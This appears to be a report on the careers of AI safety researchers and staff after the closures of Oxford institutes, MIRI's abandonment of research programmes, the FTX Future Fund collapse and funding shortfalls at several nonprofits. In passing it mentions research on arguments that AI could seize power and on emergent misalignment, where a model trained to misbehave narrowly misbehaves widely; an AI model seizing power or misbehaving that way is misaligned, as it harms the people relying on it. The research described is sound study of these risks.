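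Bales examined arguments that AI systems might seize power, including the claim that advanced systems would have to behave as if they consistently pursued a goal to avoid being exploited. Bradford Saad wrote about digital minds and about conflicts between keeping AI systems under control and treating them well. The psychologist Lucius Caviola surveyed experts and the public on how society might respond to AI that seems sentient. Patrick Butlin worked on principles for responsible research into AI consciousness. Andreas Mogensen, who had mainly written about the ethics of the distant future, had turned to consciousness and to what makes a being's life go well or badly.

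Research on AI risk depended heavily on a few of the staff. Thornley or Bales wrote or co-wrote eight of the thirteen philosophical works that the institute lists under AI risk. Where those two went therefore matters more to this research than the number of displaced staff would suggest.

The institute's website doesn't show where any of the six went. They count as unknown, probably mainly because no list of destinations was published. Butlin may have lost a post to a closure twice. Sandberg includes a 2023 report led by Butlin, with Long as second author, among the Future of Humanity Institute's work. If Butlin was on the staff there, he kept the same research agenda when he moved to the Global Priorities Institute, which closed fifteen months after the Future of Humanity Institute did.

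### Did conventional academics return to universities more often?

A philosopher with papers in *The Journal of Philosophy* should find it easier to get a university job than someone who has spent five years on macrostrategy. Philosophy departments recognize the journal and need people to teach its subjects, but no department exists for macrostrategy. If this explanation is right, the Global Priorities Institute's staff should have returned to universities more often than Bostrom's.

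The available evidence suggests that most of the displaced Future of Humanity Institute staff left university research, but doesn't settle it. Eleven of those in the table have a named employer, and only Ord clearly holds a university research post. Hammond is studying for a doctorate, but his listed job is at a foundation. The others work for nonprofits, research centres, companies or the British government.

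The Global Priorities Institute reports fourteen university placements for alumni of its predoctoral programme in economics, at Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago, MIT, the London School of Economics and other leading universities. The programme was meant to send people on to universities, and these alumni left over several years, so most probably did not leave because of the closure. Their placements are therefore weak evidence of whether a philosopher in his thirties could find a permanent post in 2025.

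The directors' careers are easier to compare. Hilary Greaves, who led the Global Priorities Institute until 2022, is still a professor of philosophy at Oxford. Her successor, Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was only taking leave from the University of Toronto, so she had a job to return to. Bostrom had been an Oxford professor since 2008, but his post ended the same year his institute closed. Closure threatens the livelihood of a researcher paid entirely from an institute's grants much more than that of an academic with a permanent post elsewhere.

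Academic discipline also seems to have affected where researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute went. Zhang and Ding became professors of political science, a widely taught subject. Both had worked on questions that political scientists recognize, such as public opinion about AI and competition between countries. But someone with a conventional background may still choose to work outside a university. Dafoe was a professor when he joined the institute and now works at Google DeepMind.

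Nobody can say how large the difference between the two institutes was without knowing where the Global Priorities Institute's postdoctoral researchers went next. These researchers have also had less time to find permanent jobs, since their institute closed more than a year after Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. A philosopher who takes a one-year research post while applying for lectureships may not get a permanent job until 2027.

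### Who is missing, and why

The people missing from these accounts are mostly junior researchers and administrators. Famous researchers are easier to follow because journalists interview them, publishers print their biographies, and new employers advertise hiring them. Ough names the next posts of Armstrong, Drexler, Ord and Sandberg, all senior figures with long careers at the institute. He mentions Singh for what she did there but doesn't say what she did next.

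Administrators are harder to trace than researchers, even junior ones. A junior researcher who stays in the field will publish papers that list a new affiliation, but an operations manager may work for years without their name appearing on anything public. At the Future of Humanity Institute, the two groups also overlapped. Sandberg recalls that its best operations staff joined research discussions and helped write papers, and Flynn arrived with a law degree from Yale and volunteered for basic office work. Such people could have gone into research, management, law or politics, so it is hard to infer where they are now from their old job titles.

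The existing lists over-represent people who stayed in the field. GovAI's affiliates still have some connection with AI governance, so a former colleague who became a schoolteacher is unlikely to be among them.

In 2020 the institute announced where eight of its ten departing scholars were going; the other two preferred not to say. From 2022 it could no longer update its website, so it could not publish similar announcements for most of the people who left during the freeze.

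## What happened when nonprofits that still had money ended or lost research teams?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up on its two main research programmes within four years, although it had enough money to continue. Its leaders had concluded that neither would produce results before AI became dangerously capable. Most of the researchers who can be traced stayed in AI safety, but one of the best known lost his salary and appealed to the public for donations. Researchers also left Open Philanthropy and the Center on Long-Term Risk, though neither organisation had decided to cut their teams.

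### The research that "largely failed"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky then realized that greater intelligence would not guarantee good behaviour, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on how to make such AI safe. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations. MIRI (2017) told its donors that its leaders had started a second line of research that year while continuing the work on agent foundations.

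In the new programme, MIRI hoped to find different methods of building AI that people could understand from the start. Engineers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network until the system performs well. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, so it is hard to inspect. MIRI's research now needed programmers as well as mathematicians, and its *2018 Update* (2018) appealed for software engineers to join. MIRI's leaders also decided to keep research private by default, because they feared that publishing it might speed up dangerous AI.

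MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019. By May 2019 it had hired three, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) gave six to eight hires as the most likely total by the end of 2019.

The programme lasted about three years. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was how MIRI had carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He gave slow progress as part of the reason, because he thought researchers had to solve the problem before someone built AI that matched human abilities.

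Funders had not forced the decision. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and spent a little over $7.4 million. It skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it wanted to settle its plans before making a case to donors.

Some of the staff on the programme left for other work, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments within MIRI. MIRI gave no names or numbers for these groups. Its annual spending fell about 30% between 2020, when its team was largest, and 2022. Part of that drop came from the end of one-off pandemic costs, such as moving staff to the countryside, so fewer people probably left than the drop suggests.

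The secrecy may have made it harder for the engineers to find their next jobs, since a researcher who has spent three years on unpublished work has little to show a new employer or grant-maker. It also makes the engineers hard to trace, because many had no public papers tying them to the programme.

### From research to policy

MIRI's leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. They continued both research programmes on a smaller scale and debated with researchers elsewhere how likely alignment was to succeed. They also helped set up a shared office for other AI safety groups, including the nonprofit Redwood Research, and often advised job-seekers who did not fit MIRI's unusual research to apply there.

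In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI would try to persuade governments to agree on an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. He explained that MIRI's leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had expected. He had recently attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of an AI catastrophe.

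Most of MIRI's researchers also expected to have little time. In an autumn 2023 poll, their median estimate was that AI with broadly human abilities would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person expected it to take 52.

One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. They accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI was best suited to research in the longer run. They suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, which could give regulators and AI companies stronger technical arguments. This would have given the theorists a place in the new strategy.

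Bourgon wrote in his announcement that MIRI would continue its alignment research programmes and expand the research team. Less than six months later, MIRI no longer had an agent foundations team.

### Why the agent foundations team left

The MIRI team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024, and its members planned to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organization. In its announcement, MIRI praised the team's research but said the two had become increasingly pessimistic that such work could yield significant results in time, given how quickly AI was advancing, and had turned to other priorities.

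MIRI's senior leaders considered keeping the team and asking it to work on something else, or turning it into an independent research group like AI Impacts, under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship and funded by gifts made specifically for it. They rejected both options and said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. In late 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves after spending $5.6 million. Those reserves would have lasted almost three years at the 2024 rate of spending, or just over two years with the growth it planned. It had intended to hold its first formal fundraiser since 2019 but decided it did not urgently need the money.

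The team might have made little difference to how long MIRI's money would last. MIRI did not publish the real figures, but as a rough estimate, suppose the team had five members who each cost $200,000 a year, including overheads. If the rest of MIRI spent $7 million a year, the top of its forecast for 2025, its $16 million would last about 27 months. Adding $1 million a year for the team would cut that to 24 months, which would still meet MIRI's minimum target.

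MIRI's leaders had reasons to be careful with money. They did not know whether donors who had paid for mathematics would also pay for campaigning, and money spent on the team could not go to new policy staff. By December 2025 MIRI expected to have only $10 million left, and it was seeking $6 million to rebuild its reserves. But the sponsorship option would have used donors' restricted gifts instead of MIRI's own funds. The leaders' rejection of it suggests they had other objections, perhaps the time needed to oversee a group whose work they had lost confidence in.

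### Should a group that wants a pause keep funding research?

MIRI's new policy seems to conflict with its reason for dropping the team. Its leaders said agent foundations research would take too long, but the international halt they were seeking would give researchers more time. After the announcement, one critic asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems that someone would have to solve during a pause.

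A MIRI employee replied that the organization still supported some alignment research and expected to support more. The employee thought the world was better off for having agent foundations work, but said MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep paying for it. Duleba, MIRI's former communications manager, also wrote later in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped technical alignment research and that nobody there wanted to halt AI forever, so the world would eventually need a technical solution.

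Soares and Yudkowsky also had an unusual view of what a pause should be for. According to MIRI, both thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not try to align AI at all. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. The critic had anticipated this reply and pointed out that those people would still benefit from earlier research.

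Others defended the separation as better for the researchers. An independent organization could raise its own money and choose its own agenda, without depending on leaders who doubted its work. It might also attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics. One supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against the decision, partly because future AI systems might be able to speed up the research if people had prepared the groundwork, but decided not to publish it after talking to the team.

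The objection is weak if it means that MIRI should have paid for agent foundations from its own reserves. MIRI's leaders thought that even their policy work was very unlikely to succeed, and they could reasonably spend their money where they saw the best odds. The objection is stronger against their refusal to sponsor the team, because sponsorship would have let other donors take the risk. The case for separation also assumed that a new home would soon be available, but none was ready when the team left.

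### Abram Demski's account

Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on a well-known introduction to agent foundations, wrote in early August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's removal, and later on applying for grants and looking for jobs.

He had not yet found funding. He wrote that for the sake of his "sanity & happiness" he was mostly taking a break from worrying about it and returning to research. He had also opened an account on Patreon, a website where people pledge monthly payments to support work they like. He did not expect it to become his main income, but would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications.

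Several readers pledged money, one of them at $500 a month, and others advised him to ask for more. One suggested adding an option of $10,000 a month, roughly the cost of a full-time researcher. Another pointed out that American donors could not deduct gifts made through Patreon from their taxes, and suggested a second website that would allow it. Donors had previously been able to deduct gifts supporting his work because MIRI was a charity.

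Demski planned to keep the same research agenda, and people inside and outside MIRI had encouraged him to do so. He studies when one intelligent system can justifiably trust another. For example, an AI that can rewrite itself needs reason to believe the new version will keep its safety properties. If the new version is more intelligent, the old one cannot predict everything it will do and must rely on general facts about it, such as its goals. Demski starts with the simpler case of a system trusting itself, and hopes eventually to show when people can trust AI.

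He intended to publish more and open some of his research calls to the public. MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he had never been clear about what would happen if the staff found something important. He also thought private research progressed more slowly because fewer people could respond to it, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

This is one person's account, and he had unusual advantages. He had a body of published work and was well known to readers who might fund him. A less prominent colleague would probably have found it harder to raise money this way.

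### Where MIRI's researchers went

By 2026 Demski had an employer again, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), where he is a research scientist according to *Abram Demski*, MATS's profile for people applying to work with him. He also mentors new researchers at MATS, the Berkeley training programme, and continues his earlier research on trust between agents. It is unknown how long he was without an employer.

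Supporters set up AFFINE partly to raise money for several former MIRI researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two recommended grants for it, of $165,000 and $79,000. At $10,000 a month each, the total would support two researchers for about a year. Someone involved later called this a relatively small amount and said researchers were still mostly applying for money separately.

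The team may have been harder to fund because its employer, MIRI, had given up on the approach. A funder who knew little about the mathematics could treat Soares and Yudkowsky's judgment as expert advice. One researcher who shares the team's broad goals complained that many people had concluded from MIRI's retreat that all such work was doomed.

Former colleagues can also influence the next grant. Soares and Bourgon were among the six evaluators on the main track of the same funding round. That track contributed $43,000 of AFFINE's $244,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published totals for each track but not individual ratings, so neither man's opinion of the application is known.

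MIRI's staff page, however, still listed Sam Eisenstat under research in 2026. MIRI's profile *Sam Eisenstat* describes his work on the foundations of reasoning and agency. The same funding round included a recommendation of $593,000 for a research programme in his name, with half going to MIRI and half to Ashgro, a nonprofit that receives grants for many small projects. MIRI was therefore still open to hosting some work on agency. Benya Fallenstein, another longtime theorist, also remained on the staff page.

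Garrabrant did not. He planned to work independently when he left, but no later position is on record. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who joined MIRI in 2017 to work on similar questions, was also missing from the page, though he may have left before the team did. MIRI named only Garrabrant when it announced the team's departure, so it is unclear how many researchers were displaced.

The staff of the 2017 programme are even harder to trace. Kmett no longer appears on MIRI's staff page. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on research and outreach at MIRI during those years, became chief technology officer of Redwood Research and led its work on interpretability, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He stayed in the same field, but has since recalled that after finishing a major paper, he and a colleague seriously considered disbanding Redwood and joining AI companies, and that staff asked how safe their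 jobs were.

Some researchers stayed with their employer but changed subject. Peter Barnett joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment and now studies how governments could use tests of AI systems in regulation. MIRI lists him on its technical governance team, which it created in February 2024. His training in physics and his earlier research on AI safety were useful for both jobs, but the change would have been greater for a theorist who specialized in mathematical logic.

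Duleba left MIRI on good terms in early 2026 to do independent alignment research, and was waiting to hear about a grant application. She was not displaced, but her move shows that not everyone at MIRI gave up on technical work when the organization turned away from it.

### Teams whose members left

Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team researched broad questions behind the funder's strategy, such as how soon AI might transform the world. It wound down in the second half of 2025 because its members, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, left for other jobs. A colleague who led a neighbouring team said that management had not decided to close the worldview team, so Carlsmith and the others do not count as displaced in this report.

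Management did close the neighbouring team, which helped Open Philanthropy choose among ways to reduce global catastrophic risks. The team's former leader explained that the funder's specialist staff knew their subjects better and had stronger contacts, so a separate team could add little. Unlike MIRI's theorists, the team's members had skills their employer still wanted. Senior managers thought they would be more useful elsewhere, and most seem to have moved to other parts of the organization.

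The two endings left Open Philanthropy with few people whose only job was research on catastrophic risks. The former team leader said that its grant-makers also do a good deal of research, so the loss was smaller than it might seem. Open Philanthropy had the money to hire replacements if it had wanted to keep a dedicated research team.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a much smaller nonprofit, so each departure mattered more. It studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, especially through conflict between AI systems. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director, but Taylor left in August. Cook stayed, and Niels Warncke led the experimental research.

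The Center on Long-Term Risk lost staff in 2024 and 2025, which did the most damage to its work with people outside the organization. It reported that the losses had significantly affected its efforts to build a community of researchers. It kept essential activities going, including its summer fellowship, but gave less attention to the rest.

The centre's research continued. Staff contributed to work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts misbehaving much more widely. They also led research on a simple way to reduce this effect, and studied bargaining methods that would leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. The centre hired Daniel Tan from its 2025 fellowship and planned to hire one to three more experimental researchers, another researcher to study when to intervene, and a community coordinator.

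A lack of money does not seem to have caused these losses. The centre was seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026 and maintain its target of a year's reserves, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended a $200,000 grant in 2025. But the centre did not explain why Clifton and Taylor left or say where they went. It also gave no staff totals, so it is too early to tell whether it has shrunk permanently or will recover once it fills the new posts.

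## What happened to staff when grants stopped?

Few of the people who lost grants for AI safety work can be traced. Among AI safety grantees, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 mostly hit individuals and small projects, and nobody published a list of what they did next. AI Safety Support, the Center for AI Policy and Arkose later shut down, at least partly because they ran out of money. None of these three nonprofits was mainly a research organization, and only one of their leaders' next jobs is on record.

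### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019. In February 2022 its charitable arm launched the Future Fund, which made grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

Estimates of how much went to AI safety vary widely. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, summarizing New York Times reporting, reports that FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. The rest is close to the $30 million that the same article says the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. The fund's own figures from June 2022 are lower, at about $20 million across 76 AI grants and investments.

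Even $20 million was a lot for the field at the time. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the main philanthropic funds had been increasing their AI safety grants by an average of about $13 million a year.

Most of the AI grants were small because of how the fund chose them. It gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI grants, worth about $11 million. An open call produced another 15, worth about $5 million, and the fund's staff chose one, also worth about $5 million. Across all subjects, nearly two-thirds of the regrantors' awards were for less than $50,000, which might support one person for several months. Someone living on such a grant had no employer to keep paying them if the money stopped.

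In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which the company had already spent, invested or given away. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, writing that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

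Korbinian Kettnaker was among those still waiting to be paid. He had started a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund for his fees and living costs. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He could not, so he asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

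Kettnaker's is one of the few named cases. Howcroft found that the fund had awarded more than $100,000 each to at least twenty researchers at leading universities. One American recipient, who asked not to be named, believed that hundreds of students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each. The recipient based that estimate on the size of online groups, and many of those students would have worked on subjects other than AI.

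### How the estate recovered its gifts

People who had already received their grants could face a clawback and have to repay the money, even if they had done nothing wrong. In a clawback, a bankrupt company's estate demands the return of money the company gave away. The estate shares what it recovers among the people the company owes, who in this case included FTX's customers.

Howcroft explains that under American law an estate may reclaim payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. For FTX, that meant payments from mid-August 2022 onwards. An estate can also pursue gifts made up to two years before the filing if the company was already insolvent when it made them. FTX's estate had two years from the filing to sue, so until November 2024 a student who received a grant in 2022 could not be sure of keeping it.

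In February 2023 the estate asked recipients of FTX money to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who refused. Its statement did not name the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None had received a formal demand by April, and many planned to wait.

Bankman-Fried gave $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In October 2023, almost a year after FTX went bankrupt, FTX's new management said in a court filing that it was seeking information about the money, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Nover's *Hard Numbers* describes this as an attempt to find out whether the estate could get the money back. A nonprofit in this position may have to pay lawyers and hold back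 money it had planned to spend on salaries.

Some recipients chose to return their FTX money. The Alignment Research Center, a technical nonprofit, had received $1.25 million. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the decision to return the money was fairly easy because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were willing to replace it. By 2024 it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative costs. BERI, the Berkeley nonprofit that handles expenses for university research groups, also returned all its FTX money. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation.

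The FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*. Its lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts would probably cost more than it recovered. But the post also reports that many people with grants below $50,000 had received clawback letters.

The FTX estate's deadline for suing grant recipients passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that recipients should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement giving it more time. Most small grantees therefore probably kept what they had been paid, but for two years they had reason not to spend it.

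### Emergency grants

The loss of the Future Fund was harder to absorb because Open Philanthropy, the field's largest remaining funder, temporarily paused most of its grants for work on the long-term future while it reconsidered its plans. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would still honour existing commitments, protect its core grantees from serious disruption, and make some urgent grants. Many other applicants would have to wait about a month.

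Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and related community-building. Grantees could apply if they had never received promised money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy warned that its standards were rising and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants, though it would take into account the benefits of stability.

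Some grantees wanted Open Philanthropy to promise to cover any clawbacks. The promise might have cost little and spared many people worry, but Open Philanthropy did not expect to make it. One reader pointed out that it could make lawsuits more likely, since an estate has little reason to sue a philosophy student who could never pay, but more if a wealthy foundation has agreed to pay for them.

Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to support career transitions for people affected by the collapse. If each person had received $30,000, that would have supported about 25 people. The rescue funding also included grants to organizations and other projects. The career transition funding is the best evidence that some people had to change their plans, but Open Philanthropy did not publish how many did or what they moved to.

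There is no public count of AI safety staff who lost their jobs because of FTX. A count of layoffs would also miss anyone who had planned to leave a software job for a year of safety research but stayed when the grant failed. Such a person is a loss to the field, but not a displaced researcher in the sense used here, because they were never employed in it.

Other funders were still short of money in 2023. That year, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals, estimated that it needed about $450,000 a month more than it had. One person who applied in April told the fund that they had emailed twice over four months and received no reply. A manager apologised for missing the messages.

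### AI Safety Support

Such a delay helped to end AI Safety Support, an Australia-based group that ran a newsletter and a discussion forum, coached newcomers, and held money for other projects. Its leader, JJ Hepburn, paused it indefinitely in 2023 and attributed the closure to both lack of money and burnout. Even if someone funded the coming year in full, Hepburn no longer wanted to be running the group when it next had to raise money.

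The group had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. Hepburn later learned that the fund had not decided because it was short of money itself. The application had apparently met the fund's normal standard, since the managers would otherwise have rejected it already.

Hepburn had also been talking to a donor who could have paid for a year of the group's work. The donor hesitated because the Long-Term Future Fund had not made a decision, and assumed that the fund's managers had concerns about the group. If the fund had told Hepburn that it was short of money, Hepburn could have told the donor, who might then have helped both the group and the fund. Hepburn thought that this kind of communication would have been an easier way to help applicants than faster decisions.

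Hepburn later started Ashgro, which provides fiscal sponsorship for AI safety projects. The original charity remained a legal entity and continued to support several other projects. It is unknown how many paid staff the paused work had employed, or where the others went.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. Most of the original team left soon after it hired its first professionals that winter. It reached its full size of ten in January 2025. A few months later its executive director, Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days, and it shut down that year.

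In under two years the centre held 406 meetings with congressional staff and published fourteen research papers. Its main proposal was a draft law requiring private audits of the most advanced AI systems and giving a small government office the power to block a system's release. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of the bills passed.

A former employee wrote that the immediate cause of the closure was lack of money, and blamed both the centre and its funders for the shortfall. The centre had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreements about strategy contributed to the early departure of two founding members.

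The employee also argued that funders favour research over advocacy. The employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, and AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate. Major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, so they may prefer work they know how to judge. Research also produces papers within a year or two, while a lobbyist may spend years building relationships that matter only when Congress is ready to act.

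The imbalance in these figures is not necessarily a mistake. Funders have reason to be more selective about lobbying than research, because clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, while a weak research project usually just wastes money. The employee accepted this argument but thought funders had taken it too far.

The centre's tax status made its position worse. It was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations and employers' matching schemes cannot give to such groups. If a foundation refused it, the centre therefore had fewer others to apply to than a technical research nonprofit would have.

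The employee's criticism of the centre is the more persuasive part of the account because they first blamed the funders, then changed their mind when several people familiar with the funding decisions told them that the centre's own failings had mattered more. In another discussion, a commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn and other funders had followed. A second commenter replied that several funders willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered the centre and turned it down for their own reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it more than once.

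This report counts the outcomes of the ten staff as unknown. Some had been in their jobs for only a few months when Green-Lowe made his appeal. One of the employee's last tasks was to collect the centre's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor organization, and several people said they would welcome one.

### Arkose

Arkose, which closed in mid-2025, had fewer known problems than the Center for AI Policy. The funders that turned it down gave very little feedback, often none. When a reader asked why they had declined, Arkose could only guess that they feared a clumsy approach might make senior researchers less interested in AI safety.

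Arkose's survey results were good but weaker than they first appear. Of the people it spoke to, 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement, which is about 40% of everyone it spoke to. The survey also took place immediately after the call, so it could not show whether anyone changed jobs.

Arkose's staff decided to "close down and pursue other options" rather than redesign their programme to suit funders. They had little money left and almost no feedback, so they would have been guessing what to change. They did not say what the other options were.

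### How Apart Research survived

Apart Research came close to the same end in 2025, when its funding was due to run out in June. It runs weekend research events for people new to AI safety and helps the most promising participants turn their projects into papers. At the time, it had eight full-time staff and had published 22 peer-reviewed papers in two and a half years.

Apart Research appealed to the public for $954,800, enough for a year and about 40% more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised over the previous twelve months. Early in the campaign, one donation page had collected $346. A quarter of the target would keep its research and events going for three months. With only $120,000, it would have to cut staff and end all its programmes, though it could continue some automated work.

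When a donor asked publicly how an established group had got into this position, Apart replied in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* that the main cause was an unexpected refusal by the Long-Term Future Fund. Apart had done better than its previous grant required and felt confident of another. According to Apart, the fund manager who assessed the application rated it second highest of all those they handled, but the fund could not afford it. The fund awarded $5.4 million in total in 2024, and a full year of Apart's work would have taken more than a sixth of that.

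Apart admitted its own mistakes. It had hired staff expecting its income to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024. It had not kept track of its funders' finances and assumed that good results would lead to another grant. It had also spent too little time meeting funders in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered their doubts before they decided.

Apart found funding for particular research projects "quite generous and available". But a grant for a specific project, such as a study of deceptive chatbot design, does not pay for the staff who organize events and supervise newcomers. Apart depended on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for those general costs. It said that groups with a single technical agenda found fundraising easier.

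Apart Research stayed open, and in a later appeal it said that it was operating at capacity and had more qualified applicants than it could support. It is unclear where the rescue money came from or whether all eight staff kept their jobs.

Apart had some advantages in its public appeal that Arkose and the Center for AI Policy lacked. Dozens of former participants wrote testimonials, and some credited Apart with their new jobs in AI safety. Apart also had published papers, project grants and sponsors. Arkose had no comparable research record, and Washington's conventions kept the Center for AI Policy from naming the congressional offices that had accepted its edits. These differences may explain why only Apart survived, but the reason could also have been a single large donor.

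Apart's fiscal sponsor was Ashgro, which Hepburn started after AI Safety Support ran out of money. Ashgro was handling Apart's accounts and legal work when Apart nearly ran out of money too.

### When the largest donor narrows its giving

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, decided to stop funding several smaller areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It also chose not to enter new areas for the time being. The subjects it declined to fund included research on digital minds. Some of the other areas also concerned AI, but most of the list was never published.

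Moskovitz explained that he was limited by more than money. Each grant could also take up his attention, hurt his reputation and require time to defend, and he was less willing to accept this for work he did not strongly believe in. Critics thought "limited capacity" was a polite way to say that he and Tuna did not consider the work valuable. The two explanations are compatible, since a donor will put up with more trouble for a project he believes in.

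The decision affected organizations that nobody at Good Ventures had examined. Even if Open Philanthropy's staff thought a group studying digital minds was excellent, Good Ventures would not fund it, and the staff could only look for another donor. Open Philanthropy also raised its standard for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention, so unusual projects in the remaining areas became harder to fund too.

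A change at Open Philanthropy could affect small groups that had never applied there. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the Long-Term Future Fund received about half its money from Open Philanthropy.

Oliver Habryka said Open Philanthropy had also discouraged some attempts to broaden the field's funding. He runs Lightcone, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, and had been building Lightspeed Grants, a system to help more donors give to AI safety. He largely stopped, in substantial part because Open Philanthropy ended its support for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more donors in the field and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He expected his withdrawal to help in the long run by making organizations look for other funders.

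Good Ventures partly reversed its decision in October 2025, when it became willing to support work on digital minds and to consider more proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and macrostrategy. The Global Priorities Institute had closed two months earlier, so any of its digital minds researchers who needed a new post that summer were looking for one while the field's largest donor still excluded their subject.

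### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was closing because its managers had decided they could do more good in other ways, not for lack of money. When the fund began in 2017, few other funders paid for AI safety work. By 2026 several funders ran large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, and others wanted to know how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

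One manager said more money did not make him want to evaluate more applications, because he thought the field had a greater shortage of people who could spot important work that others had missed. Full-time grant-making left him too little time to develop that judgment. The fund had tried to solve this by using managers who spent most of their time on research or running organizations, but that work now seemed more valuable to them than choosing grants.

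Legal risk was another reason. The fund operated within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited time and money. Many of the grants that most excited the manager went to individuals, companies or groups doing work close to political advocacy. These grants created more legal work and risk for the charity than ordinary grants to nonprofits, and he had started avoiding some of them. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

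The managers divided the fund's remaining balance between two successors. About a quarter went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin leads under the same charity. It accepts applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals. The managers gave it a new name because they thought the old fund's reputation rested on their own judgment, and that donors should not credit a different team with that judgment.

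The managers kept control of the other three-quarters and planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new grant-making system. Its evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. Moskovitz was among the donors, two years after Good Ventures narrowed its giving.

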